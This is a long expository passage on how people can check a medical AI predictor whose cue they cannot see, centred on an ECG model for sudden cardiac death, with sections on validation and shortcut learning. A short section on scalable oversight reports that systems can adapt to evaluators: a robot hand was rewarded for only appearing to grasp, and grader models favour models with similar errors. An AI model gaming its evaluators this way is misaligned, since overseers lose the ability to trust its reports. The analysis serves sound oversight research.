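To check the scores on traces 3 and 4, the overseer needs a way to tell the two patients apart without using the predictor. The later outcome is one way, since one of them died, but staff may change the outcome if they treat a patient because of the score. A heart ultrasound might tell them apart today if the extra risk comes from a weak heart muscle. A second, independently built predictor might also work.

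By Mahran's criterion, an added observer must tell apart at least one pair of cases that the existing observers cannot. A second cardiologist who also finds the two traces normal and identical adds nothing. Asking the predictor to explain its score doesn't add an independent observer either, because the explanation comes from the same system.

The criterion is too generous in one way, because hospital record numbers meet it. They separate every pair of patients but are useless for predicting who will die. Mahran makes the general point that telling two cases apart is necessary but not sufficient for judging them correctly.

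It is also too strict, because it ignores noise. It treats two equally trained readers as one observer, but averaging readers' scores improves accuracy. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021), in *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, had 19 radiologists judge 60 cases from half-second glimpses. Their individual AUCs averaged 0.77, while their averaged scores had an AUC of 0.85. In a second experiment, the averaged impressions of 53 radiologists had an AUC of 0.76, a deep-learning tool had 0.79, and the two combined had 0.88. That set included only 20 cancers, so the gain is uncertain, but it is the kind an overseer would hope for from a separate channel.

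How much another noisy observer adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the others. If *n* observers have errors of equal size, and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, averaging leaves this share of the error variance:

(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

For 19 independent readers, that would be about 5%. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about two independent readers would be enough to produce the rise from 0.77 to 0.85, so the radiologists must have shared much of their error.

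Language models can share even more of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of each pair of models. By the formula, averaging all three models' forecasts leaves 85% of the error variance, compared with 33% if their errors were independent. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so averaging three of them would leave 40% to 53%.

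Using a better model as the checker may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) both found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. The first paper also found more similar errors among models from the same developer. In the second, language models used as graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. But a checker that is different does not always have to be stronger. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a model of the same size from another family caught errors on multiple-choice exam questions as well as a much stronger model did, although greater strength helped on trivia.

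Networks that read heart traces may share fewer errors than language models do, or more if they learned from the same hospital's records. A hospital can measure the overlap on past cases with known outcomes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they do so on 94% of cases, the excess over chance is 12 of a possible 18 percentage points, or 0.67. This measure is called *error consistency*, and Goel and colleagues build on it. At 0.67, the second model's agreement would be fairly weak support for the first model's prediction.

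### What one case can show, and what takes many

An overseer who cannot judge the cue can still check a good deal about an individual case, though some questions cannot be answered from a single case.

| Question | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|
| Does this record belong to this patient? | This case: identity, date, earlier records |
| Is the recording sound? | This case: electrode positions, noise, a repeat recording |
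| Has anyone tested the predictor on patients like this one? | This case, and a description of the test patients |
| Does the overseer know an important fact that the input lacks? | This case: the chart, the examination, the patient |
| How often is the predictor right? | Many cases with known outcomes |
| Do about 30% of patients scored at 30% have the outcome? | Many cases with known outcomes |
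| How much do scores change with a new recording or a rebuilt model? | Many repeated recordings or several models, but no outcomes |

People can help by checking whether a recording was made correctly. *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal* examined heart traces recorded with the wires in the wrong places, and the machine's automatic reading missed every misplacement that human readers agreed on.

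A repeat recording can reveal a problem even when both traces look fine. In *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk*, Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial machine that reads ten seconds of normal heartbeat and estimates whether the patient already has intermittent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It sorts patients into four risk levels. In 149 patients with two recordings less than four minutes apart, the level stayed the same for 49%, moved by one for 46% and moved by two for 5%. The software gave identical results when the researchers reran it on stored traces, so the changes came from the recordings. Standard measurements of the traces did not differ noticeably between patients whose level changed and those whose level did not.

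The researchers also warn that moving the chest electrodes up or down by one rib space often shifted the result by two or three levels, but this claim is harder to judge from their data. Agreement with the first recording, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.47 after they moved the electrodes up and 0.33 after they moved them down. But it was also only 0.47 when they repeated the standard recording 15 minutes later, and there were just 30 participants.

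One of those participants, a 28-year-old volunteer, went from the lowest risk level to the highest in that time. The manufacturer's instructions exclude anyone under 40, people with pacemakers, and several other groups. An overseer can apply these exclusions without knowing anything about the cue. But in this study, excluding the ineligible participants hardly changed how often the results varied, so passing the eligibility check did not make a score reliable.

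If two of a predictor's outputs contradict each other, people can tell that it has made an error without knowing the right answer. For example, if it gives a patient a higher risk of dying within one year than within five, at least one figure must be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) develops tests for contradictions like this in models whose answers people cannot verify, such as chess programs that play better than any human. A predictor can still be wrong even if its outputs are consistent.

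The accuracy of a single patient's predicted risk can't be checked directly, because that risk can't be measured. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) points out that only averages over groups can be measured, and that every patient belongs to many groups with different averages.

Models that perform similarly well on average can also disagree widely about individuals. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five kinds of model to the same six facts about 6,087 patients who might have had a clot in a leg vein. The AUCs were all between 0.81 and 0.84. Yet a logistic regression put one patient's risk at 36%, a neural network put it at 37%, and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) put it at 3%. Estimates for another patient ranged from 0% to 10%,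 when the decision threshold was 2%. Poor calibration explains part of this, but even the well-calibrated models differed enough to put some patients on opposite sides of the threshold. The doctors could see all six facts, so hidden cues did not cause the disagreements. Riley, in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argues that models should report the uncertainty in each estimate, which most do not.

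When two predictors disagree about many patients, outcomes can show that at least one is wrong. Suppose the first predictor gives 1,000 patients clearly higher risks of death than the second does, averaging 20% against 8%. The first predicts 200 deaths and the second 80. If 190 die, the second predictor is wrong about this group, and raising its scores for them by 11 percentage points makes it more accurate. Roth and colleagues prove that repeating this step soon produces two predictors that nearly agree about almost everyone.

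They note that agreement does not guarantee truth, since both predictors may miss the same thing. They suggest spending more expert time on the few people on whom the predictors still disagree, or giving those people the benefit of the doubt. When the cue is hidden, the extra time is worthwhile only if the experts can do more than look at the same record again.

### Supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors

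AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the broader problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. One proposal relies on experts who can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that an illness is not a heart disease even if she doesn't know what it is.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, turn such rejections into an estimate of accuracy. Each question has *K* possible answers and a specialist for each answer. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's answer is the right one. When the specialist says no, they record whether the AI system avoided the rejected answer. A system that is right always avoids it, and a system that is wrong has chosen it with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If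 *A* is the system's accuracy and *q* is the share of rejected answers it avoids, then

1 − *q* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1), so *A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids 90% of the rejected answers is 70% accurate. A rejection carries less information than a full answer, so in this example about 386 rejections give the same precision as 100 full answers.

On questions from the American medical licensing exam, accuracy estimates from 300 rejections per run averaged 92.7%, the same as the accuracy measured with the full answer key. The method did much worse at sorting a small set of Japanese company reports into 16 industries, where the estimate was 11% with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from the answer keys, so their simulated specialists never made mistakes. Real specialists would make some, and the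 formula magnifies them. With four options, if 2% of the recorded rejections rule out the right answer, a perfect system appears to be 94% accurate.

This would not help much with the heart-trace predictor. It chooses between only two outcomes, so ruling one out would establish the other, and no specialist can rule out either by looking at the trace. The method is more promising when a predictor chooses among several diseases and each specialist has a separate test for one of them.

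Hospitals find out which patients died, but an AI system's research plan may never produce an outcome that settles whether the plan was good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether existing proposals for scalable oversight work on research tasks of this kind. Yin and colleagues accept a similar limit, since there is nothing for their estimate to measure if people can't give feedback and it is unclear what would count as a right answer.

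A system may also adapt to the people who evaluate it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour. More generally, Mahran proves that a system able to make every distinction its evaluator makes, and more, can behave exactly as if it made only the evaluator's distinctions. The proof does not show that any particular system does this. Mahran's remedy is again a channel that the system cannot influence.

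The network that predicts death from heart traces learned from recorded deaths, so its training did not favor scores that evaluators would approve of. A hospital could introduce that problem by retraining the network on whether cardiologists accepted its scores. Cardiologists would tend to reject high scores on traces that look normal to them, and the network would learn to stop giving those scores, including the correct ones.

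## Checking the predictor against outcomes

A network retrained on cardiologists' reactions would learn from *expert labels*, which are experts' own readings of the cases. Expert labels are just as unsuitable for testing a hidden cue. Suppose a cardiologist reads 1,000 patients' heart traces and calls 900 normal and 100 abnormal. Within a year 60 of the patients die, 35 with traces the cardiologist called abnormal and 25 with traces called normal. A predictor flags all 100 abnormal traces and 50 of the normal ones, and 15 of those 50 patients die. The predictor has therefore flagged 50 of the 60 patients who died, with 35 more false alarms than the cardiologist. If it were scored against the cardiologist's readings instead of the deaths, all 50 extra flags would count as errors, and a program that copied the cardiologist would get a perfect score.

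A test against expert labels cannot show that a predictor detects more than the experts do. That requires *outcome labels* (records of what later happened) or at least a measurement from a different instrument. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Obermeyer (2025) argues that such testing is fairly easy because medical predictors forecast things that people can measure. The test data must be new to the predictor and represent the whole population.

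Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and AI researcher at Berkeley, was describing his own work on sudden cardiac death, an unexpected death from a heart-related cause, usually within an hour. He and four colleagues published the study in *Nature* in June 2026. They collected 441,614 heart traces from a region of Sweden and linked them to death certificates. Predicting these deaths accurately could save lives, because an implanted defibrillator can stop many of the rhythms that cause them. *Nature* also released the referees' objections and the researchers' replies, under the title *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning*. The figures in those replies come from an earlier version of the predictor, which the researchers tested on different patients.

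### Choosing an outcome

Death from any cause is the easiest outcome to record, but a predictor trained on it would flag many people with cancer or kidney failure, whom a defibrillator cannot help. The outcome should be as close as possible to what the overseer could prevent.

Sudden cardiac death is a closer match, but it is harder to establish. Nearly every death has a certificate, but the certificate may give the wrong cause. Experts can investigate each death individually, but a researcher interviewed by touchCARDIO says this has been done for only a handful of patient groups, too few for large studies. Hospitals also record ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia, the dangerous rhythms that a defibrillator treats, but only if someone is monitoring the heart when they occur.

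Obermeyer and colleagues trained their predictor on death certificates and tested it abroad against investigated cases and recorded heart rhythms. When they presented the work at seminars, a sizeable minority of the audience, especially cardiologists who study sudden death, distrusted the certificates and found the investigated cases more convincing. Specialists in defibrillators cared most about the recorded rhythms.

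### Finding the missing outcomes

Outcomes are often missing for some cases because an earlier decision prevented or hid them, as with the Pennsylvania prisoners who did not get parole. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. Medical researchers have long known one form of it as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which studies it in heart traces. Doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, so the patients with a known diagnosis are unrepresentative.

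This matters a great deal when humans cannot perceive the cue. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a blocked artery. Doctors test the 200 who look ill and find 70 of the blockages. A predictor flags 120 of the tested patients, 60 of whom have a blockage, and 80 of the untested patients, 20 of whom do.

| What the hospital does about the 800 untested patients | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
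|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 86% | 50% |
| Counts them as healthy | 86% | 30% |
| Tests them all | 80% | 40% |

The 20 blockages that only the predictor found are the reason for using it. To credit the predictor for such blockages, the hospital can test everyone or, at lower cost, a random sample of the 800. Otherwise the results will omit them or count them as false alarms.

Sometimes nobody can find out the missing outcomes afterwards. Differences between decision-makers can partly solve this problem. If a court assigns cases at random and some judges release many more defendants than others, the lenient judges' cases show what happens to people whom a strict judge would have detained. Estimating the predictor's performance is harder when the judge saw something that the file does not contain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows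 that researchers may then be able to calculate only a range for that performance, unless they assume that the file explains who was released.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead uses experts' guesses about whether patients would have recovered neurologically when their treatment hid that outcome. This is reasonable if experts can judge the case, but if the prediction depends on a cue they cannot perceive, it brings back the original problem with expert labels.

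The Swedish study also had gaps. The death certificates ended in December 2016, so a patient whose trace was recorded that summer could have died the next spring without appearing in them. The researchers counted such patients as survivors only if health records showed contact with a doctor more than a year after the trace. They left out the rest, about 5% of recordings in the earlier version. These probably included people who had died and healthy people who had no reason to see a doctor.

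The researchers also tested the predictor only on people without a defibrillator, since a working device prevents the death that the predictor is supposed to forecast. This excluded many patients whom doctors had already recognised as at risk. The results describe people whom doctors had not given a defibrillator, who are also the people a hospital would most want to find.

### Locking away untouched data

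Developers try many versions of a predictor and keep the one that scores best, so its score is partly luck. In the earlier version, the AUC had a standard error of about 0.013. If developers compared 20 equally good versions, each with an independent error of that size, the winner's measured AUC would on average be about 0.024 higher than its true AUC. The real effect is usually smaller, because versions tested on the same patients share much of their error.

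The usual protection is to set some data aside and not look at them until the predictor is final. Obermeyer and colleagues trained the earlier version on 30% of the Swedish patients, tested it on another 30%, and kept the remaining 40% in what they called a lockbox. They split the data by patient, so no one's traces could appear in more than one part. They told *Nature* that, if the paper went forward, they would retrain the predictor on the first 60%, freeze it, and report its results on the lockbox data. They acknowledged that these results might change the editors' minds.

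The published results come from a locked set of this kind, according to Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026).

| | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish test recordings | 89,414 | 119,541 |
| Patients in that test | 29,108 | 35,885 |
| AUC for sudden cardiac death | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| Share of recordings flagged | 1.8% | 2.2% |
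| Sudden cardiac death within a year among those flagged | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| AUC for dangerous rhythms, US | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| AUC for future arrhythmic arrests, Taiwan | 0.769 | 0.767 |

The Swedish results improved, perhaps because the final predictor was trained on twice as much data. They would probably have worsened if the earlier figures had owed much to luck, so the improvement is good evidence that the predictor works for new patients in the same region. It does not show how well the predictor works elsewhere or in later years.

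The number of recordings also makes the test look larger than it was. A follow-up table for the earlier version lists 538 recordings that preceded a sudden cardiac death, but they came from only 112 people. Recordings from the same person are not independent, so a hospital should count patients rather than recordings when it works out how certain a result is.

### Calibration and the high-risk group

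Sudden cardiac death is rare, and some common measures are almost uninformative for rare outcomes. In the earlier version, 0.52% of Swedish recordings preceded a sudden death within a year. The predictor's yes-or-no flags were right for 97.9% of recordings, but a program that never flagged anyone would have been right for 99.5%. The predictor's Brier score was 0.005, where lower is better. Giving every patient the same risk, *q* = 0.52%, would also score 0.005, because the Brier score would then be *q*(1 − *q*).

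The calibration curve is more informative. The researchers sorted recordings into ten equal groups by predicted risk and compared each group's predictions with its observed death rate. They differed by about 0.1 percentage points on average. But the highest-risk group held 10% of the recordings, while the predictor flagged only 1.8%, so the curve could look good even if the predicted risks for flagged patients were badly wrong. A hospital should separately compare the average predicted risk with the observed death rate among flagged patients.

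The check should also compare predictions with outcomes among patients who differ in ways the predictor cannot detect. The sudden-death predictor was well calibrated in most subgroups, but patients who had had an ultrasound of the heart died suddenly more often than predicted. Doctors had presumably ordered many of those ultrasounds because something worried them. An overseer who knows that a colleague was worried about a patient may therefore have reason to think the patient's risk is higher than predicted.

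The researchers set the decision threshold so that flagged patients would be at similar risk to patients without a device in trials of defibrillators. In the median trial, 4.9% of those patients died suddenly each year. But the American College of Cardiology's *Optimizing the Primary Prevention of Sudden Cardiac Death* (2025) puts the yearly risk at 10% to 15% in the early, pivotal trials in heart failure, and at about 3% in recent trials of drug treatment. The results of older trials may not apply to patients who take better drugs, so the right threshold is still debatable.

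Out of 10,000 recordings in the earlier version, the predictor flagged about 176. About 11 of these preceded a sudden death within a year, which is roughly twelve times the average risk. Another 41 sudden deaths, about four out of five, followed recordings that the predictor had not flagged. An overseer should therefore not treat the absence of a flag as a reason to cancel a test the patient needs anyway.

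### Testing at other sites

A predictor can pass a lockbox test by using a shortcut, such as a quirk of one hospital's machines, because the locked data contain the same quirk. Testing it on data from elsewhere can reveal this. Obermeyer and colleagues tested their predictor, without adjusting it, on records from a large American health system and on a registry of cardiac arrests at a hospital in Taiwan. These tests were not fully independent, because Obermeyer co-founded both the company that maintains the American data and the non-profit that hosts the Taiwanese data.

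The American data recorded dangerous rhythms instead of deaths, so they cannot show whether a predicted 5% risk of sudden death corresponds to an actual 5% risk in America. The predictor did rank patients well by their risk of these rhythms. In the published version, the AUC was 0.822, and 29.1% of the riskiest 2.2% of recordings were followed by a dangerous rhythm within a year, compared with 3.8% of recordings overall.

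One referee asked how a new hospital would choose a threshold. The researchers had at first flagged the top 1.8% everywhere, which requires knowing the scores of the whole local population in advance. They then applied the Swedish threshold, a predicted risk of 4%, to the American recordings, and it flagged 22.6% of them. A hospital that had planned for about 180 flags per 10,000 recordings would have had 2,260.

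Of the flagged American recordings, 10.9% preceded a dangerous rhythm, so the flags were not obviously wrong. The researchers believe that Americans are less healthy than Swedes and vary more in health, which would explain why their scores were higher and more spread out. American hospitals also have a financial reason to look for these rhythms and document them. If a Swedish patient has a dangerous rhythm and nobody records it, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. This may partly explain why the earlier version predicted the rhythms better in America (AUC 0.792) than in Sweden (0.743).

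The Taiwanese test was much smaller, with 4,107 recordings. The 95% confidence interval for the earlier AUC ran from 0.72 to 0.88. The researchers chose patients who later had an arrest and a comparison group from the emergency department. The AUC is still meaningful in such a sample, but the positive predictive value depends mainly on how many comparison patients the researchers included.

Another referee objected that these populations and outcomes were too different from the Swedish ones, and suggested moving the foreign tests to a supplement or removing them. The researchers added warnings but kept the tests, because no single definition of sudden cardiac death is satisfactory and the predictor did reasonably well on all three definitions used. Keeping them was reasonable, since a shortcut specific to Swedish machines or death certificates would probably not also have worked for heart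 rhythms in the American data and cardiac arrests in the Taiwanese data. But a hospital still needs to check the predictor's threshold and calibration on its own patients.

Checking this predictor against outcomes could be difficult, because the researchers did not give the referees the *weights*, the tuned numbers needed to run the network. The researchers said they wanted to release the weights but were unsure how European privacy law would apply. One referee called the omission disappointing.

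### An outcome the predictor should not predict

A heart trace contains information about much more than the heart. *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram* lists earlier networks that detected kidney disease, cirrhosis, anaemia and COVID-19 from traces. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* describes a study in which predictions from traces had an AUC above 0.7 for more than 70 clinical outcomes. A network might therefore predict sudden cardiac death just by recognising people who are old and ill, many of whom would not benefit from a defibrillator.

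To check whether the predictor was mainly detecting poor health, Obermeyer and colleagues ran what they called a placebo test. They measured how well it distinguished patients who later had a non-arrhythmic arrest, one that did not start with a dangerous rhythm, from patients who had no arrest. If so, it should do about as well here as it did for arrhythmic arrests. In the earlier version, the AUC was 0.585 for non-arrhythmic arrests (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.66) and clearly higher for arrhythmic ones. The interval lies above 0.5, the value expected by chance, so the predictor probably did detect general illness to some extent.

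The result is encouraging, though other figures from the earlier version fit it less well. Dangerous rhythms were almost twice as common as sudden deaths across all the Swedish recordings (0.94% against 0.52%), but only about half as common among the flagged recordings (3.4% against 6.1%). A referee asked whether the predictor was predicting deaths that no defibrillator could prevent.

The researchers accepted that this was possible and added it to the paper, but they thought it more likely that many flagged patients died before anyone could record the rhythm. They simulated a population in which every patient with a dangerous rhythm either had it recorded or died of it. In the simulation, the share of recorded rhythms fell among high-risk patients even when testing was only about 10% less common in the riskiest tenth of patients.

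The real fall looks too large for such a small difference. In the simulation, the share of events that appear as recorded rhythms equals the share of patients tested. In the Swedish figures, recorded rhythms made up about 64% of events overall and 36% among flagged patients, so testing would have to be just over half as common in the flagged group. That could happen if flagged patients' arrests are especially sudden, but some of the deaths may also have had other causes.

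### Comparing with current practice

Doctors now choose patients for defibrillators mainly by *ejection fraction*, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. They measure it by ultrasound. In the published version, patients with a low ejection fraction made up 1.9% of the Swedish sample, and 4.6% of them died suddenly within a year. The predictor flagged 2.2% of the sample, and 7.0% of those patients died suddenly within a year.

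Only 13.9% of the flagged group had a known low ejection fraction. Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*, writes that ejection fraction failed to identify the other 86.1%. But most people in the sample had no ejection fraction on record. The figures for the earlier version show how much these missing measurements matter. The last column can be calculated from the others and the share of each group that the predictor flagged.

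| Ejection fraction | Recordings | Died suddenly within a year | Died, if flagged | Died, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% or less | 1,922 | 4.4% | 11.6% | 3.1% |
| Above 35% | 17,631 | 0.8% | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Not on record | 69,861 | 0.34% | 4.9% | 0.29% |

Slightly more than half of the flagged recordings came from people in the last row, who had no ultrasound result on record, so these cases are not failures of ultrasound. The comparison shows that the predictor finds people whom current practice misses, which is what a hospital needs to know. It is weaker evidence that a heart trace is a better test than an ultrasound.

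Patients who were flagged despite a normal ultrasound are better evidence on that point. In the published version, 6.4% of them died suddenly within a year, a higher rate than among patients with a low ejection fraction. The table also suggests that the two measures work best together. Among patients with a low ejection fraction, those the predictor flagged died suddenly almost four times as often as those it didn't flag.

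The researchers also compared Brier scores among patients with a recorded ejection fraction. The predictor scored 0.011, and so did a formula based on ejection fraction, age and sex. Assigning every patient the group's average risk would also score 0.011, so this comparison cannot show whether the predictor or the formula is better.

### Whether a defibrillator would help

A high risk of sudden death does not prove that a defibrillator would prevent it. The researchers looked at flagged patients who already had one, using a regression of the form

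risk = *a* + *b* · *H* + *c* · *D* + *d* · *H* · *D*

where *H* is 1 for flagged patients and 0 for others, and *D* is 1 for patients with a defibrillator. The number of interest is *d*, the extra difference that a device makes in flagged patients. Suppose that 0.4% of unflagged patients without a device die suddenly each year, and 0.9% of those with one. Devices do not cause these deaths. Doctors give them to people they are worried about, so *c* is +0.5 points. If 7% of flagged patients without a device die, we would expect 7.5% of those with one to die. If only 4% do, *d* is −3.5 points, and the death rate is 47% lower than expected.

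In the published version, the rate of sudden cardiac death was 54.4% lower than expected. The earlier version reported a 60.3% reduction in deaths from all causes, a different measure. When the researchers applied the same method to patients with a low ejection fraction, the result was close to that of randomised trials.

The method assumes that doctors choose who gets a device in the same way in both groups, but they may not. If doctors mostly withheld devices from flagged patients who were too frail for surgery, the flagged patients with devices would have lived longer even without them. The researchers added a clearer warning about such unmeasured differences after a referee asked for one. The agreement with past trials is reassuring, but it concerns patients whom doctors select by a familiar rule, and most flagged patients do not meet it.

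No trial has yet tested defibrillators in patients chosen by this predictor, and the researchers agree that trials are necessary. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose who gets a defibrillator (*AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*).

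### The slur in lead aVL

The researchers then built a *generative model*, a network that produces artificial heart traces, to investigate what the predictor had detected. Guided by the predictor's scores, the model changed the shape of a real patient's low-risk trace step by step until the predictor scored it as high-risk. A cardiologist can compare the original and altered traces to see what changed.

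Many of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, but one was not in the medical literature. The main spike ended in a slur instead of a sharp downstroke in aVL, one of the 12 *leads* in a standard trace. Each lead shows the heart's voltage from a different direction. The slur might come from scarring that breaks up the electrical signal as it crosses the heart muscle. The MRI scans available for some flagged patients showed subtle, widespread scarring, but nobody has confirmed the link with biopsies.

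A referee was surprised that a single lead would matter so much. The researchers repeated the experiment several times, and the change was always most visible in aVL. They then measured how abruptly the voltage changed during the main spike, using two simple formulas that anyone can apply to a trace. In aVL, each formula predicted sudden cardiac death with an AUC of only 0.58, compared with 0.84 for the whole predictor. Results were similar in most other leads, and the best, 0.63, came from lead III.

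The researchers also trained 12 new networks, each on a single lead. Their AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.82 (0.79 for aVL), so the information is spread across the whole trace, even though people can see it most easily in one place. Combining the leads mattered most for finding the patients at highest risk. When each network flagged the same share of recordings, 6.1% of those flagged by the full predictor preceded a sudden death, compared with about 2% to 5% for the single-lead networks.

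Another referee asked whether the slur was just a sign of a known conduction problem that tilts the heart's electrical axis. In the earlier version, one of the two measures in lead aVL still predicted sudden death after the researchers adjusted for the axis and other standard measurements. Its effect was about as large as the axis's. The second measure did not clearly add anything in aVL, though it did in several other leads.

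The slur is a real scientific finding, but an overseer cannot use it to check a score. A cardiologist will sometimes find it in patients at low risk and often fail to find it in patients whose high scores are correct. Other ways of exposing a cue may produce a more useful sign.

### Using the score to choose further tests

Obermeyer says doctors can use the score just to decide who should have more tests, and he does not recommend implanting a defibrillator because of a high score. "You don't have to believe the AI at all," he told Scientific American. If doctors use the score this way, a false alarm means an extra test and some worry for the patient instead of an operation. The test also gives the overseer new evidence about the patient.

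HospiMedica's *AI Detects Hidden ECG Marker of Sudden Cardiac Death* (2026) reports that the researchers next plan to run the predictor on hospital databases in Sweden, Taiwan and the United States, notify flagged patients, and offer them a patch that monitors the heart continuously.

If only flagged patients wear the patch, however, the predictor's threshold determines whose outcomes anyone observes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this problem. Suppose 220 of 10,000 people get a flag and a patch, and the patches detect dangerous rhythms in 20 of them. The hospital knows that 9% of flagged patients had such a rhythm, but not how many unflagged patients did. It could find out by also giving patches to 220 unflagged people chosen at random. If 18 of them had dangerous rhythms, the flag would be nearly useless for deciding who should wear a patch, but if only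 one or two did, the flag would be well worth acting on.

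## Finding out what the cue is

A predictor can predict outcomes well by using a shortcut, and an overseer who cannot see the cue cannot notice this by checking individual cases. Suppose a hospital records the heart traces of 200 ward patients on one machine and those of 800 clinic patients on another. Within a year, 40 ward patients (20%) and 20 clinic patients (2.5%) die. The ward machine adds electrical noise too faint for anyone to see. A predictor that detects only this noise gives every ward patient a risk of 20% and every clinic patient a risk of 2.5%. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC is 0.75.

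A cardiologist looking at a trace could not tell that the score depends on which machine recorded it. Tracking flagged patients would not reveal this either, because one in five would die, as predicted. But the score adds nothing to knowing that the patient is on a ward, and if the hospital swapped the two machines, the AUC would drop to 0.25, which is worse than guessing.

Something very similar happened with chest X-rays. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government research centre. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from both places combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on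 those from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, because about 91% of the images with pneumonia, but only 20% of those without, came from Mount Sinai.

Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two places. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished the emergency department's portable X-rays from those of the inpatient wards without error in 6,254 images. People can miss even an obvious cue if they don't think to look for it, and the researchers found this one only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

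Radiologists can see pneumonia on an X-ray, so they would sometimes notice if a predictor gave a high score to an image with clear lungs. They lose this check when they can't see the genuine cue either, because a good predictor and one that relies on a shortcut would then both give high scores to some records that look normal.

### Testing for a shortcut

The table shows how five tests would work on the invented predictor that detects the ward machine's noise.

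| Test | What the hospital does | Result | How the test could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site | Runs the predictor at a hospital that uses one machine for everyone | AUC falls to 0.5 | The new hospital might also have separate ward machines |
| Matching | Compares patients who died with survivors recorded on the same machine | AUC falls to 0.5 | Staff may not have noted which machine they used |
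| Masking or filtering | Removes the frequencies that contain the noise | AUC falls to 0.5 | The machine might affect the trace in other ways |
| Reading internal features | Trains a simple model to identify the machine from the numbers the network computes on the way to its score | The simple model succeeds | A network can compute such numbers without using them |
| Altering the cue | Adds the ward machine's noise to clinic traces | Predicted risk rises from 2.5% to 20% | Someone has to suspect the noise first |

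When Zech and colleagues tested their network on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, its AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815. Those images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Many groups trained networks on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so the networks could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks and tested them on images from a different source, where they lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler networks did no better. The drop remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling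 did not explain it.

A predictor can also use a shortcut that works everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, at hospitals they had not trained on. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, testing at the new one will not expose the shortcut. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tubes might score well at any hospital yet miss untreated patients.

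Matching can expose this kind of shortcut. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect fractures in hip X-rays. They then compared 207 X-rays with fractures to about as many without, matching them more strictly each time.

| How the researchers chose the comparison images | AUC |
|---|---|
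| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, department, urgency of the order and other hospital details | 0.52 |

By the last row the network did no better than chance. It had apparently learned which patients tend to have fractures, and how hospitals handle them, instead of what a fracture looks like. This was a fairly crude network, trained on whole X-rays shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, only 572 of which showed fractures. The researchers gave the same test to a better hip-fracture network from Adelaide, which first zoomed in on the joint. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although there were fewer recorded details to match on.

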